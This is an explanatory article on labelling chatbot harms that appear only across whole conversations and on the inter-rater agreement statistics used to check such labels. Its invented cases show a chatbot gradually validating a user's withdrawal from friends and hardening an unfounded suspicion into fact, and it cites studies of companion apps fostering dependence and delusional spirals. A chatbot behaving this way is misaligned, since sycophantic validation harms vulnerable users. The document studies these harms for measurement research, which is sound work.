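# Annotator Agreement and Construct Validity for Harms That Exist Only Across Whole Conversations

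## What it means for a harm to exist only across a whole conversation

Talking with a chatbot may harm people in ways that appear only across many messages. A person who turns to a chatbot every evening for comfort, advice or company may come to depend on it in an unhealthy way, or may become convinced of what began as a vague worry, even though each reply was harmless. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call these "interaction harms". Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write of "trajectory-level harms" such as regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance. Anyone who wants to count such harms, detect them automatically or train chatbots to avoid them needs conversations labelled by raters (also called annotators or coders). The labels are useful only if the raters largely agree and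 if each label captures the harm it names.

### Two invented conversations

Ruth, an invented user, tells a chatbot that she is tired and does not feel like going to a friend's birthday dinner. The chatbot replies that it is fine to skip a party when she is worn out. A week later, in the same chat, she mentions that the friend sounded cold on the phone, and the chatbot replies that this must have hurt. She asks whether she has to answer a group message about a weekend away, and the chatbot replies that she does not owe anyone an instant answer. When she says that talking to it is easier than talking to her friends, it replies that it is glad to help and that she can come back whenever she likes. By the end of the month, Ruth has turned down four invitations. A sensible friend might have given any one of these replies, but each makes it a little easier for her to stay at home, and the chatbot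 never suggests that she call the friend.

Owen, also invented, tells a chatbot that a colleague knew about a meeting Owen had mentioned only by email, and he wonders whether the colleague reads his email. In the second message, the chatbot replies that this is possible, though someone else may have mentioned the meeting. Owen then describes an odd look in the corridor, and by the eighth message the chatbot is referring to "the pattern you have noticed". In the fourteenth, it advises him on how to behave around a person who may be monitoring him. In the twentieth, it helps him draft a complaint that opens with the dates on which the colleague read his email. Since his first message, Owen has given no new evidence about whether anyone read his email.

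A turn is one message from the user or the chatbot, so Owen's exchange has twenty turns, ten on each side. A conversation is the sequence of turns in one chat, whether it lasts ten minutes or, like Ruth's, a month. A conversation-level harm shows only in the pattern across many turns or many conversations. Owen's case is an example of drifting framing, a gradual change in how a subject is presented, with no single turn that makes the change. In his conversation, the chatbot's framing moved from a guess to a settled fact.

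Ibrahim and colleagues describe two reasons why anyone who examines one reply at a time misses such a pattern. Behaviour is "compositional" when each response can pass as benign but the repetition causes harm, as in Ruth's conversation. It is "emergent" when it appears only after several turns. Owen's conversation has elements of both. A tester who sent his opening message and graded the answer would have recorded a cautious, balanced reply, because the unqualified language appears only later.

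Not every change of view in a conversation is drift. *BeliefShift* (2026), a proposed benchmark for chatbots that talk with the same person over many sessions, separates a user who revises an opinion because of new evidence from one whose opinion moves because the model keeps nudging. It adds that the two look alike on the surface. If Owen had found a record of a login from his colleague's computer at turn 10, the firmer wording at turn 14 would have been reasonable. A person labelling his conversation therefore has to notice the change in wording and check whether anything in between justified it. That check requires judgement, since one reader may count the look in the corridor as weak evidence and another as none at all.

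### The chatbot, the user and the effect on the user

The instruction "label this conversation for unhealthy dependence" doesn't specify what the rater should look at. One option is the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether its replies encouraged Ruth to stay away from her friends. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider only this behaviour, because developers have the most direct control over it. They define eight things that a chatbot may do, including presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships and framing the user's return as meeting its own emotional needs. They label each reply separately and add up the labels over time, because a single affectionate reply may be harmless when a series of them is not.

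A rater could instead judge the user's behaviour, for example by asking whether Ruth turns to the chatbot for comfort that she used to seek from friends. The answer might be yes even if the chatbot had urged her in every reply to go to the party. Emotional overreliance concerns the user's behaviour in this sense. It means reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, following the taxonomy in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

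Ruth's transcript also cannot show the chatbot's effect on her, such as whether she is lonelier at the end of the month than she would otherwise have been. She may have turned down the invitations because she had the flu, or she may see the same friends every day at work and never have mentioned it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that raters can classify what a model wrote by reading it, but that establishing its impact requires measuring the person. Finding manipulative language in a reply, for example, does not show whether it changed the user's decision. Because the claim is causal, it also depends on what Ruth would have done without the chatbot, which even a complete diary of her month would not show.

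Definitions in use often combine features of the conversation's text with effects on the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) separates healthy engagement from concerning use by signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A rater may see attachment in what a user writes, but learns whether it comes at the expense of the rest of the user's life only if the user mentions it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) uses Morrin and colleagues' term "epistemic drift" for a progressive weakening of a person's confidence in shared reality. A conversation's framing can drift without that change in the person; for example, Owen might read the draft complaint, laugh at himself and close the window.

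### Potential harm and harm that has occurred

Because the effect often lies outside the transcript, many researchers label the potential for harm instead. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from earlier work between actual harms, which have occurred, and potential harms, which have yet to occur. It also separates both from the chatbot behaviours that lead to them. Much potential harm never occurs, so describing it as harm that has "yet to occur" is slightly misleading.

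A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which rates conversations for "disempowerment potential", argues that this position carries such potential however well the doctor behaves, and that the patient loses out only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their best interest. A transcript occasionally contains a sign of actual harm, such as a user returning to say that they regret following the chatbot's advice. The absence of such a sign proves little, because people who regret a decision have no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

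A figure for potential harm may overstate the number of people harmed, because many users dismiss what they read. It may also understate that number, because a conversation that looks harmless to a stranger can hurt someone in a fragile state. A label of potential harm can still be a good label, provided nobody later reads it as evidence that someone was harmed.

### Why a toxic message is easier to label

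When a chatbot insults a user in one message, a rater can point to the words, and a colleague who doubts the label can check them. In Ruth's conversation, no single message shows the harm. The evidence is spread over a month of turns, and part of it is what's missing, such as any encouragement to see her friends. A rater has to read everything, remember it and form an impression of the whole.

Breaking a conversation into pieces makes it easier to read, but labellers must then decide what counts as one instance. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an interview with a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. Her team found it hard to decide whether an exchange full of interruptions should count once or three times, and settled on larger units of text because that would make the labellers agree more. A remark repeated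 several times therefore counted only once, although she said that repetition matters to how listeners take it. Larger units are a poor choice for conversation-level harm, which may consist mostly of repetition.

Raters must also decide where the threshold for harm lies. Insults vary in severity too, but a little emotional support from a chatbot is often good, so the rater has to find the point at which there is too much of it. Nguyen and colleagues look for compulsion, exclusivity or lost autonomy instead of setting a limit on the amount. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) takes a related approach from research on compensatory use of technology. It separates problematic use from frequent use by its negative consequences, loss of control and displacement of activities the person values. Both approaches are better than counting hours, but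 a rater must still decide how much exclusivity is too much, and displacement, again, happens outside the chat. In Owen's case, the rater has to distinguish reassurance from endorsement. Anderson and colleagues warn that validation can slide from one into the other, and "that sounds stressful" is not far from "you are right to be on your guard".

Raters also do not know the user. The same evening routine may be a lifeline for a housebound person and a way to withdraw for a student who has stopped going to lectures. Whether it counts as a loss depends partly on what that person wants from life.

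Role-play also makes messages harder to interpret. A user who writes "I can't live without you" may be sincere or may be speaking a character's line in a vampire romance. Akpinar and colleagues exclude prompts that ask for role-play or creative writing because they want to measure the chatbot's own behaviour, not a character's. Nguyen and colleagues exclude transcripts that consist solely of storytelling because a character's words may not reflect the user's state of mind. These exclusions handle the clear cases, but many conversations move in and out of a story, and a line in the story can also be sincere. Namvarpour and colleagues point to earlier research in which people use role-play to express real feelings and rehearse difficult situations.

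### Agreement and correctness

Raters are trying to label a construct, a property that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from signs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which is related to income, education and occupation but isn't the same as any of them. Unhealthy dependence is also a construct. To label it, a research team first has to say what it means by the term, then turn that meaning into a codebook, the written definitions and rules that raters follow. The detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies serve much the same purpose.

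Once researchers have the labels, they need to check them for reliability and validity. Reliability is whether a measurement can be repeated. For labels, this mostly means inter-rater reliability, or how consistently different raters label the same material. Validity is whether the measurement is right, such as whether a conversation labelled "dependent" really involves dependence. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, and that researchers have to support it with argument and evidence.

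A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, a codebook might instruct raters to mark dependence wherever the user expresses affection for the chatbot. Three raters read the chats of a retired teacher who asks for recipes and signs off every time with "love you, you're a gem". All three mark him as dependent and pass over Ruth, who never wrote an affectionate word. They agree perfectly, but they have measured how warmly users write rather than how dependent they are. Adding raters or training them longer would not help, because the raters already follow the rule correctly and the error is in the rule itself.

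Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call reliability a prerequisite for showing that a coding scheme is valid, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. They add that good agreement does not ensure validity, because two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) points out that correcting statistically for noise among annotators can improve an estimate of the construct but cannot establish that the panel measures that construct.

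Disagreement also needs interpreting. Harvey and colleagues trace faulty labels to several sources, three of which matter most for whole conversations. Ambiguity means that the instructions are too unclear to settle the label, for example because the codebook does not define "exclusive". Impossibility means that the data contain too little information, as when raters must guess whether Ruth still sees her friends at work. Subjectivity means that the label depends on the rater's own values, such as a view of how much solitude is good for people. A clearer codebook can resolve ambiguity but cannot supply missing facts about Ruth, though it can make them seem known. If its rules require raters to assume that Ruth no longer sees any friends she doesn't mention, agreement will rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

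Studies of these labels therefore need to address two questions. The first is how often people who read the same conversation independently give it the same label, and whether their agreement holds up for dependence and drifting framing, where the signs are faint and the cases rare. The second is whether users whose conversations are marked as harmful are in fact worse off outside the chat, and whether users who are merely warm, frequent or playful go unmarked. The answers matter for the software that developers build from these labels. A detector, meaning any automatic classifier that flags a harm, learns to reproduce whatever its raters agreed on. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot, so those judgements shape the chatbot's behaviour. For both, random errors in the labels tend to average out over many examples, but more data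 only entrenches errors that lean one way.

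## How agreement between raters is measured, and what rare harms do to the figures

Two people who each label the same 1,000 conversations as dependent or not dependent will agree on some of them by chance. Percent agreement, the share of conversations to which both give the same label, includes these chance agreements. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, considers it a useful baseline but warns that it can overestimate reliability when one label is much more common than the other, as is always the case with a rare harm. For example, two raters who label every conversation "not dependent" without reading them will have 100% agreement.

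### Coefficients for categories

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this luck:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rate of flagging. If one rater flags a share *a* of the conversations and the other a share *b*, then Pe = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. It suits two raters and labels with no order, such as "dependent" and "not dependent".

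Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each conversation, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree:

Pi = Σ nj(nj − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of raters and nj is the number who chose label *j*. If two of three raters flag Ruth's conversation, one of the three possible pairs agrees and Pi is 1/3. Po is the average of Pi over all conversations. Pe is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Every conversation needs the same number of ratings.

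Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if labels were paired at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it is practical when each rater reads only some of the conversations. Researchers can also choose how to count a disagreement, so alpha can handle categories, ordered scales or numbers. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that for yes/no labels with none missing, alpha and the Fleiss-type coefficient differ only by a small-sample adjustment, which vanishes as the number of labels grows.

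Some codebooks grade severity as none, mild, moderate or severe. On such a scale, "mild" against "moderate" is a smaller disagreement than "none" against "severe", and Cohen's weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ wO / Σ wE

For each pair of ratings, O is the share of conversations that received that pair, E is the share expected by chance, and *w* is the size of the disagreement. With linear weights, *w* is the number of steps between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number. A disagreement between "none" and "severe" therefore counts three times as much as a one-step disagreement under linear weights and nine times as much under quadratic weights.

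### The intraclass correlation for scores

When raters give scores, say from 0 to 10 for how dependent a user seems, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms of it and explained how to choose among them. The two that matter most here assume that the same raters score every conversation and stand for a larger pool of possible raters. Each score is then the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the conversation, an effect of the rater (some are harsher than others) and a residual. If Vc, Vr and Ve are the variances of those three effects, then:

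ICC(2,1) = Vc / (Vc + Vr + Ve)

ICC(2,k) = Vc / (Vc + (Vr + Ve) / k)

ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one rater's score, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the mean of *k* raters' scores. If Vc is 4, Vr is 1 and Ve is 5, the ICC is 0.40 for a single rater and 0.80 for the mean of six raters. If a paper reports "ICC = 0.80" without naming the form, readers cannot tell how reliable a single rater's score is.

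Another form, ICC(3,1), leaves out Vr, so it measures only whether raters rank conversations alike. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC reveals systematic differences between raters. If Vc is 4, Vr is 5 and Ve is 1, ICC(2,1) is 0.40 but ICC(3,1) is 0.80. These raters order the conversations in much the same way but use different parts of the scale, so agreeing on what a score of 7 looks like would remove most of the disagreement. If Vc is still 4 but Vr is 0 and Ve is 6, both ICCs are 0.40 and agreeing on what a score looks like would not help.

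| Kind of label | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Categories, two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Categories, three or more raters, equal numbers of ratings | Fleiss' kappa |
| Categories, ordered scales or numbers, with missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered scale, two raters | Weighted kappa |
| Numerical score, when one rater's score will be used | ICC(2,1) |
| Numerical score, when the mean of *k* raters will be used | ICC(2,k) |

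### Customary thresholds

Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale for kappa in 1977. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces it, values below zero are poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* sets a stricter standard for alpha, with a minimum of 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. For the ICC, many researchers follow Koo and Li, whose cut-offs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 separate poor, moderate, good and excellent reliability. *Reliability of a Wearable Motion Tracking System* applies them to measurements of neck movement.

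Nobody derived these numbers from the consequences of mislabelling, and Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, points out that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to estimate roughly how common dependence is, but far too low to decide which users receive a warning. Menzner and Leidner also object that the lowest value a coefficient can reach depends on the number of raters and how often they use each label, so the same figure can fall at different points in the possible range in different studies.

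### Twenty flags in a thousand conversations

Suppose two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 conversations for dependence. Both flag the same 10, and each flags another 10 alone. Neither flags the remaining 970, so they agree on 980 conversations, or 98%.

Each rater flags 2% of conversations, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), which is about 0.49. This counts as "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, even though the raters agree on 98% of conversations.

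The low kappa reflects real disagreement, although methodologists often call it a paradox. Each rater marked as harmless half of the conversations that the other flagged. Positive agreement measures this directly. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both raters, or 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 50%. Negative agreement, the same calculation for the "harmless" label, is 99%. When a harm is very rare, kappa comes close to positive agreement because the many easy negatives contribute almost nothing to it. For anyone who wants to find dependent users, the kappa of 0.49 is therefore a better summary than the raw agreement of 98%.

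If the two raters shared none of their flags, they would still agree on 96% of conversations, and kappa would be −0.02. The same pattern appeared in *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and its assessment, where a few rare flags that did not overlap pushed alpha to zero or below despite high raw agreement. Rarity was only part of the explanation. The study also traced some of the negative values to faults in the scoring rubric, and for one criterion the groups of raters had given the rare low mark to different submissions. A low coefficient for a rare label is therefore a reason to read the disputed cases before concluding that the statistic is misleading.

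The estimate of kappa is also less precise than a sample of a thousand conversations would suggest, because only 30 of them carry any flag. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.68, which runs from "fair" to "substantial" agreement.

### What an enriched sample changes

Reading 1,000 conversations to find 20 harmful ones is expensive, so researchers often enrich the sample. They use keywords or an LLM judge to pick out likely cases, and the raters read mostly those. Kappa on the enriched sample can differ a good deal from the kappa the same raters would reach on ordinary conversations.

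Menzner and Leidner simulated raters who know the right answer but have a 10% chance of flipping each yes/no decision. The Fleiss-type kappa averaged 0.63 when 50% of items had the label and 0.52 when 20% did. Their formula gives about 0.12 when 2% do. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would include 20 harmful ones, and each rater would flag about 18 of them along with about 98 harmless ones. Most flags would be mistakes, and because the raters err independently, they would seldom flag the same harmless conversations.

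The two raters with 20 flags each make far fewer false alarms. Their counts would arise if 20 conversations were harmful and each rater independently caught about 14 of them and wrongly flagged about 6 others. In an enriched sample of 1,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, raters with the same error rates would each flag about 76, and about 50 of those would be flagged by both. Kappa would rise to 0.63, although percent agreement would fall.

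Enrichment can also lower kappa. Suppose a filter keeps the 30 conversations that at least one rater flagged and 70 of the 970 that neither flagged. The raters' labels are the same, but most of the easy cases are gone.

| Sample | Flags per rater | Shared flags | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary conversations, 20 harmful | 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 conversations, 100 harmful, same error rates | 76 | 50 | 95% | 0.63 |
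| The 30 flagged conversations and 70 unflagged ones | 20 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |

So the same two raters' agreement is "moderate", "substantial" or "fair" depending on how the conversations were chosen. The figure in the second row also holds only if the added cases are no easier than the original ones. A keyword filter tends to find blatant cases, such as users who write that they cannot live without the chatbot, and would miss Ruth's. If each rater caught 90 of the 100 harmful conversations because they were blatant, kappa would be about 0.83, but this would reveal little about how the raters handle conversations like hers.

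Researchers can correct part of the distortion if they record how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. In the last row, counting each of the 70 unflagged conversations about 14 times restores the original proportions and the kappa of 0.49. This weighting cannot account for harmful conversations that the filter could not have selected.

### Gwet's AC1: a correction or a flattering figure?

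The statistician Kilem Gwet considers kappa's idea of chance mistaken. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he argues that raters classify textbook cases with little or no error and guess only on hard ones, whereas kappa's formula for Pe holds only if all ratings are independent. His coefficient AC1 keeps the form of kappa and replaces Pe. For yes/no labels:

AC1 = (Po − γ) / (1 − γ), with γ = 2π(1 − π)

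π is the average share of conversations that the two raters flag. Gwet assumes that a guessing rater is equally likely to choose either label, and he estimates how often raters guess from how evenly they use the two labels. His estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when they flag half the conversations and close to 0 when they flag almost none. Half of all guesses agree by luck, which gives γ. In one of his examples, two clinicians classify patients with spinal pain and agree on 65% of them. Kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.53.

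For the two raters with 20 flags each, γ is 0.039 and AC1 is 0.98, twice kappa. A team under pressure to show reliable labels would naturally prefer AC1. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media posts, reports both coefficients for checks in which the annotators judged most items correct. In some subsets one annotator chose the common label every time, and kappa was 0.000. The paper attributes the low kappas to the prevalence paradox and takes the high AC1 and raw agreement as signs of strong reliability. But if one rater never uses the other label, the data contain no evidence that this person can tell the two labels apart. The rater may be able to do so easily, but a reliability study needs cases that would show it.

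In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) show that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is also the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate disagree. As a label becomes rarer at a fixed level of percent agreement, kappa falls, because more of the agreement is expected by chance, while AC1 rises. In one of their examples, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the minimum possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Menzner and Leidner report a similar result from a simulation in which raters who drew their labels at random, with a 20% chance of a positive, had an average AC1 of 0.53.

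For rare conversation-level harms, AC1 depends very little on whether two raters flag the same conversations. If each rater flags 20 of 1,000 conversations and they have none in common, AC1 is 0.96. If they have 10 in common, it is 0.98. It is also 0.98 if one rater flags 20 and the other flags none.

Defenders of kappa also have an answer to Gwet's original complaint. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. On this view, a low kappa is the correct result for a sample of almost uniformly harmless conversations, because the raters had little to distinguish. Kappa's Pe is a sensible benchmark, since two people who have learned nothing from a conversation should score about zero, although Gwet is right that raters don't label at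 random and Pe describes poorly how they work. For rare harms, AC1 makes raters look more reliable than they are, and Landis and Koch's scale is not suitable for interpreting it. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, applied that scale to AC1, and Vach and Gerke note that many others followed.

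In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), people rated single chatbot replies to adversarial prompts on a five-point scale of harmfulness. About 81% of the ratings were in the lowest category for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o but 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference that a reader given only AC2 would miss. Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to disagreements between neighbouring categories. Severe ratings were also rarer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left raters less to agree on. They chose one of the two most severe categories in 4% of its ratings, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

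Long codebooks can also inflate AC1. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators look for 31 kinds of bias in four news sentences and never use 20 of the labels. AC1 is 0.90 when calculated over all 31 labels and 0.65 when calculated over only the 11 that were used. The Fleiss-type coefficient is 0.23 in both cases. A codebook with dozens of conversation-level harms, most of them absent from the sample, would have the same effect.

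### Why averaging helps, and what it leaves untouched

If one rater is unreliable, several together may still be reliable. Suppose that each score is the sum of a true value T and an independent error E, with variances VT and VE. The reliability of one score is ρ = VT / (VT + VE). In the mean of *k* scores the true value stays the same, while the independent errors partly cancel and their variance falls to VE / k. The reliability of the mean is therefore VT / (VT + VE / k). Multiplying top and bottom by *k* and dividing both by VT + VE gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

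ρk = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The course notes *Quantifying Reliability* give an example of a measurement with a reliability of 0.40. Doubling its length raises this to 0.57, and tripling it to 0.67. By the same formula, the combined ratings of six raters with an individual reliability of 0.40 have a reliability of 0.80, and another six raters add only about 0.09.

Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because their errors partly cancel. Suppose Ruth's true level of dependence is 5 out of 10, and three raters give her 3, 6 and 7. Their errors are −2, +1 and +2, and the mean is 5.3, which is closer to the true level than any of the three scores. The Spearman-Brown formula also applies to averaging across turns, provided that the errors are independent. If the score of one turn has a reliability of 0.20 as a measure of how affectionate a chatbot generally is, the mean of ten turns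 has a reliability of 0.71.

Averaging scores over turns can also hide conversation-level harm. Suppose raters score how firmly the chatbot asserts that Owen's colleague reads his email. The scores in Owen's conversation climb steadily from 1 to 9, while every turn in another user's conversation scores 5, so both conversations average 5. The mean may be highly reliable and still hide the drift, which is the harm the raters were supposed to find.

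Errors that all raters share do not cancel either. Suppose the retired teacher who signs off with "love you, you're a gem" has a true dependence of 1. If every rater adds 5 points for the affectionate words, three raters might give him 5, 6 and 7. Their mean is 6, and a hundred more raters would only make that estimate more precise.

A shared bias can even raise the reliability figure. If the true variance is 4 and the error variance is 6, the reliability of one rater is 0.40. If all the raters also respond to affectionate language, and this adds a variance of 5 unrelated to dependence, the added variance counts as real differences between conversations because the raters share it. The reliability of one rater then rises to (4 + 5) / 15 = 0.60. Averaging six raters cuts the error variance to 1 and raises reliability to 9 / 10 = 0.90, but only 4 / 10 of the variance in those means reflects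 dependence. Even with an unlimited number of raters, that share could not exceed 4 / 9, or 44%.

### Generalizability theory

Spearman-Brown combines every source of error in one term. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, separates them. Researchers collect scores from several raters on several turns of many conversations, then estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. Each turn belongs to one conversation (the fifth turn of Ruth's chat has no counterpart in Owen's), so the analysis treats turns as nested within conversations. The variances in this table are invented.

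| Source of variance | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Some conversations show more dependence than others | 2 |
| Rater | Some raters are harsher across all conversations | 1 |
| Conversation × rater | Raters differ over which conversations are worrying | 2 |
| Turn within conversation | Some turns show more signs than others | 1 |
| Rater × turn, and residual | Raters read particular turns differently, and other noise | 4 |

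One rater's score for one turn has a reliability of 2 / 10 = 0.20 as a measure of the conversation. Averaging over several raters and turns divides each error variance by the number of raters, the number of turns, or their product, depending on the source of the error. With *r* raters who all score the same *t* turns, the total error variance is 1/r + 2/r + 1/t + 4/(rt).

A project that can pay for 20 judgements per conversation could have one rater score 20 turns. The error would be 1 + 2 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 3.25, and the reliability 2 / 5.25 = 0.38. Four raters who score five turns each make the same number of judgements, but their error is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.15 and their reliability 0.63. Extra turns could not raise the single rater's reliability above 0.40, because that person's harshness and particular view of each conversation affect every score.

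The separate components also help in choosing a remedy, because a single ICC can be equally low whichever component is large. If the rater component is large, the raters need calibration, for instance by discussing what a score of 7 means. A large conversation × rater component is more serious. It means the raters disagree about which users are dependent, because either the codebook is ambiguous or their values differ.

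The theory treats turns as interchangeable samples from a conversation, but that assumption fails when the framing drifts. The change from turn to turn in Owen's chat would enter the analysis as error, although it is what the researchers want to measure. For such harms, raters should score the whole conversation, or the change between its beginning and end, and researchers can then study the other sources of variance. If researchers are interested in the user, they can use several conversations per user in place of the turns. None of these approaches reveals a bias that every rater shares.

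### What a study should report

For yes/no labels, the most useful thing a study can publish is a table showing how many conversations both raters flagged, how many each flagged alone and how many neither flagged. Readers can calculate percent agreement, positive agreement, kappa and AC1 from those four numbers, without relying on the coefficient the researchers chose. With more than two raters, the equivalent is the number of conversations that received no flags, one flag, two flags and so on. Each harm needs its own counts, because an average over a long codebook can hide a rare harm on which the raters hardly agree.

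Researchers should choose the main coefficient before seeing the results, as Menzner and Leidner recommend, and state its exact form, including whether it describes one rater or the mean of several. James asks for confidence intervals, and for rare harms these often matter more than the coefficient. If the sample contains several conversations from the same user, the interval should account for this, because thirty flagged conversations from three people carry less information than thirty from thirty people.

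The report should also explain how the conversations were sampled, what share of them each rater flagged, and what kappa is after the sample is reweighted to match ordinary use. It should say whether raters read whole conversations or excerpts, and whether they worked alone. If raters discussed their labels, the report should give the agreement from before the discussion, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* does, because agreement afterward mostly reflects the discussion itself. Later researchers will also want these numbers because low reliability weakens any correlation between the labels and what happens in users' lives.

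Publishing a few disputed conversations with each rater's reasons often helps readers more than reporting the agreement figure to another decimal place. James also recommends publishing evidence of validity alongside the reliability figures, such as a comparison with an external reference. In Ruth's case, that would mean finding out whether she still sees her friends.

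## Researchers coding real chat logs by hand

In 2026, two research teams read and labelled conversations between real users and chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues looked for emotional overreliance and its consequences in the chats of companion-app users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made great scientific discoveries with it. Both teams labelled individual turns rather than whole conversations.

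### Separate codes for reliance and harm

Adult users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, donated their chats after answering an earlier survey. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, which left 114 from 110 people. Their codebook, the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, has 49 codes. Fourteen describe how a user relies on the chatbot, such as turning to it for comfort or letting it decide whether an emotional reaction is justified. The other 35 describe adverse outcomes, from sadness and lost confidence to isolation and divorce.

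An adverse state counts as harm only if the coder can link it to the chatbot, for example because the chatbot caused or intensified it, or because it resulted from the user's reliance. If a user writes that he is grieving for his father, the grief gets no harm code, because it began outside the chat. Coders record reliance and harm separately, so the researchers can count how often the two occur together. If the codebook had defined overreliance as reliance that hurts the user, every case of overreliance would have involved harm by definition.

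The codebook does not fully separate reliance from harm, however. One harm code, "dependency", covers reliance on the chatbot for support or guidance that becomes excessive or reduces autonomy. It accompanied the reliance code for emotional dependence more often than any other harm did, with 11 co-occurrences, but the two definitions overlap so much that this is weak evidence about consequences. Some episodes also illustrate both reliance and harm. When a man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name. Nguyen and colleagues use his angry reply as an example of both a reliance behaviour, distress when the chatbot departs from its expected role, and a harm.

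Coders can also have to guess how a feeling relates to the chatbot. One user found the conversations comforting and told the chatbot that they had not realised how lonely they felt until they started talking to it. The paper presents this as a negative emotion associated with the relationship. The chatbot may have deepened the loneliness, relieved it, or just given the user a chance to mention it.

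### What the agreement figures count

Five of the paper's authors tested the codebook on five transcripts in two rounds. Three to five of them then independently coded each transcript, using the surrounding dialogue as context. Afterwards they reviewed the combined labels, discussed disagreements and kept the codes that a majority supported.

Krippendorff's alpha, calculated before that review, had a median of 0.76 across the 36 codes for which the team could estimate it. The median was 0.73 for reliance codes and 0.78 for harm codes. All but two codes reached 0.60. The lowest alpha was 0.531, for compulsive return, which covers users who keep coming back despite trying to stop or knowing that their use has bad consequences.

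The median raw agreement of 76.5% is harder to interpret, because coders normally agree on almost every turn when a code is rare. The coders confirmed compulsive return in only one of 12,726 user turns, yet raw agreement on that code was 56.2%. If that percentage were calculated over all user turns, they would have disagreed about the code more than 5,000 times.

The raw agreement figures also cannot have been calculated on the same set of turns as the alphas. With yes/no labels, expected disagreement is at most about one half, so alpha cannot exceed about twice the raw agreement minus one. For the harm code "distress", a raw agreement of 76.7% would limit alpha to about 0.53, but the reported alpha is 0.837. Counting a turn as agreed only when every coder gave the same label would raise this limit, but it would still not explain the divorce code, which has a raw agreement of 33.3% and an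 alpha of 0.662.

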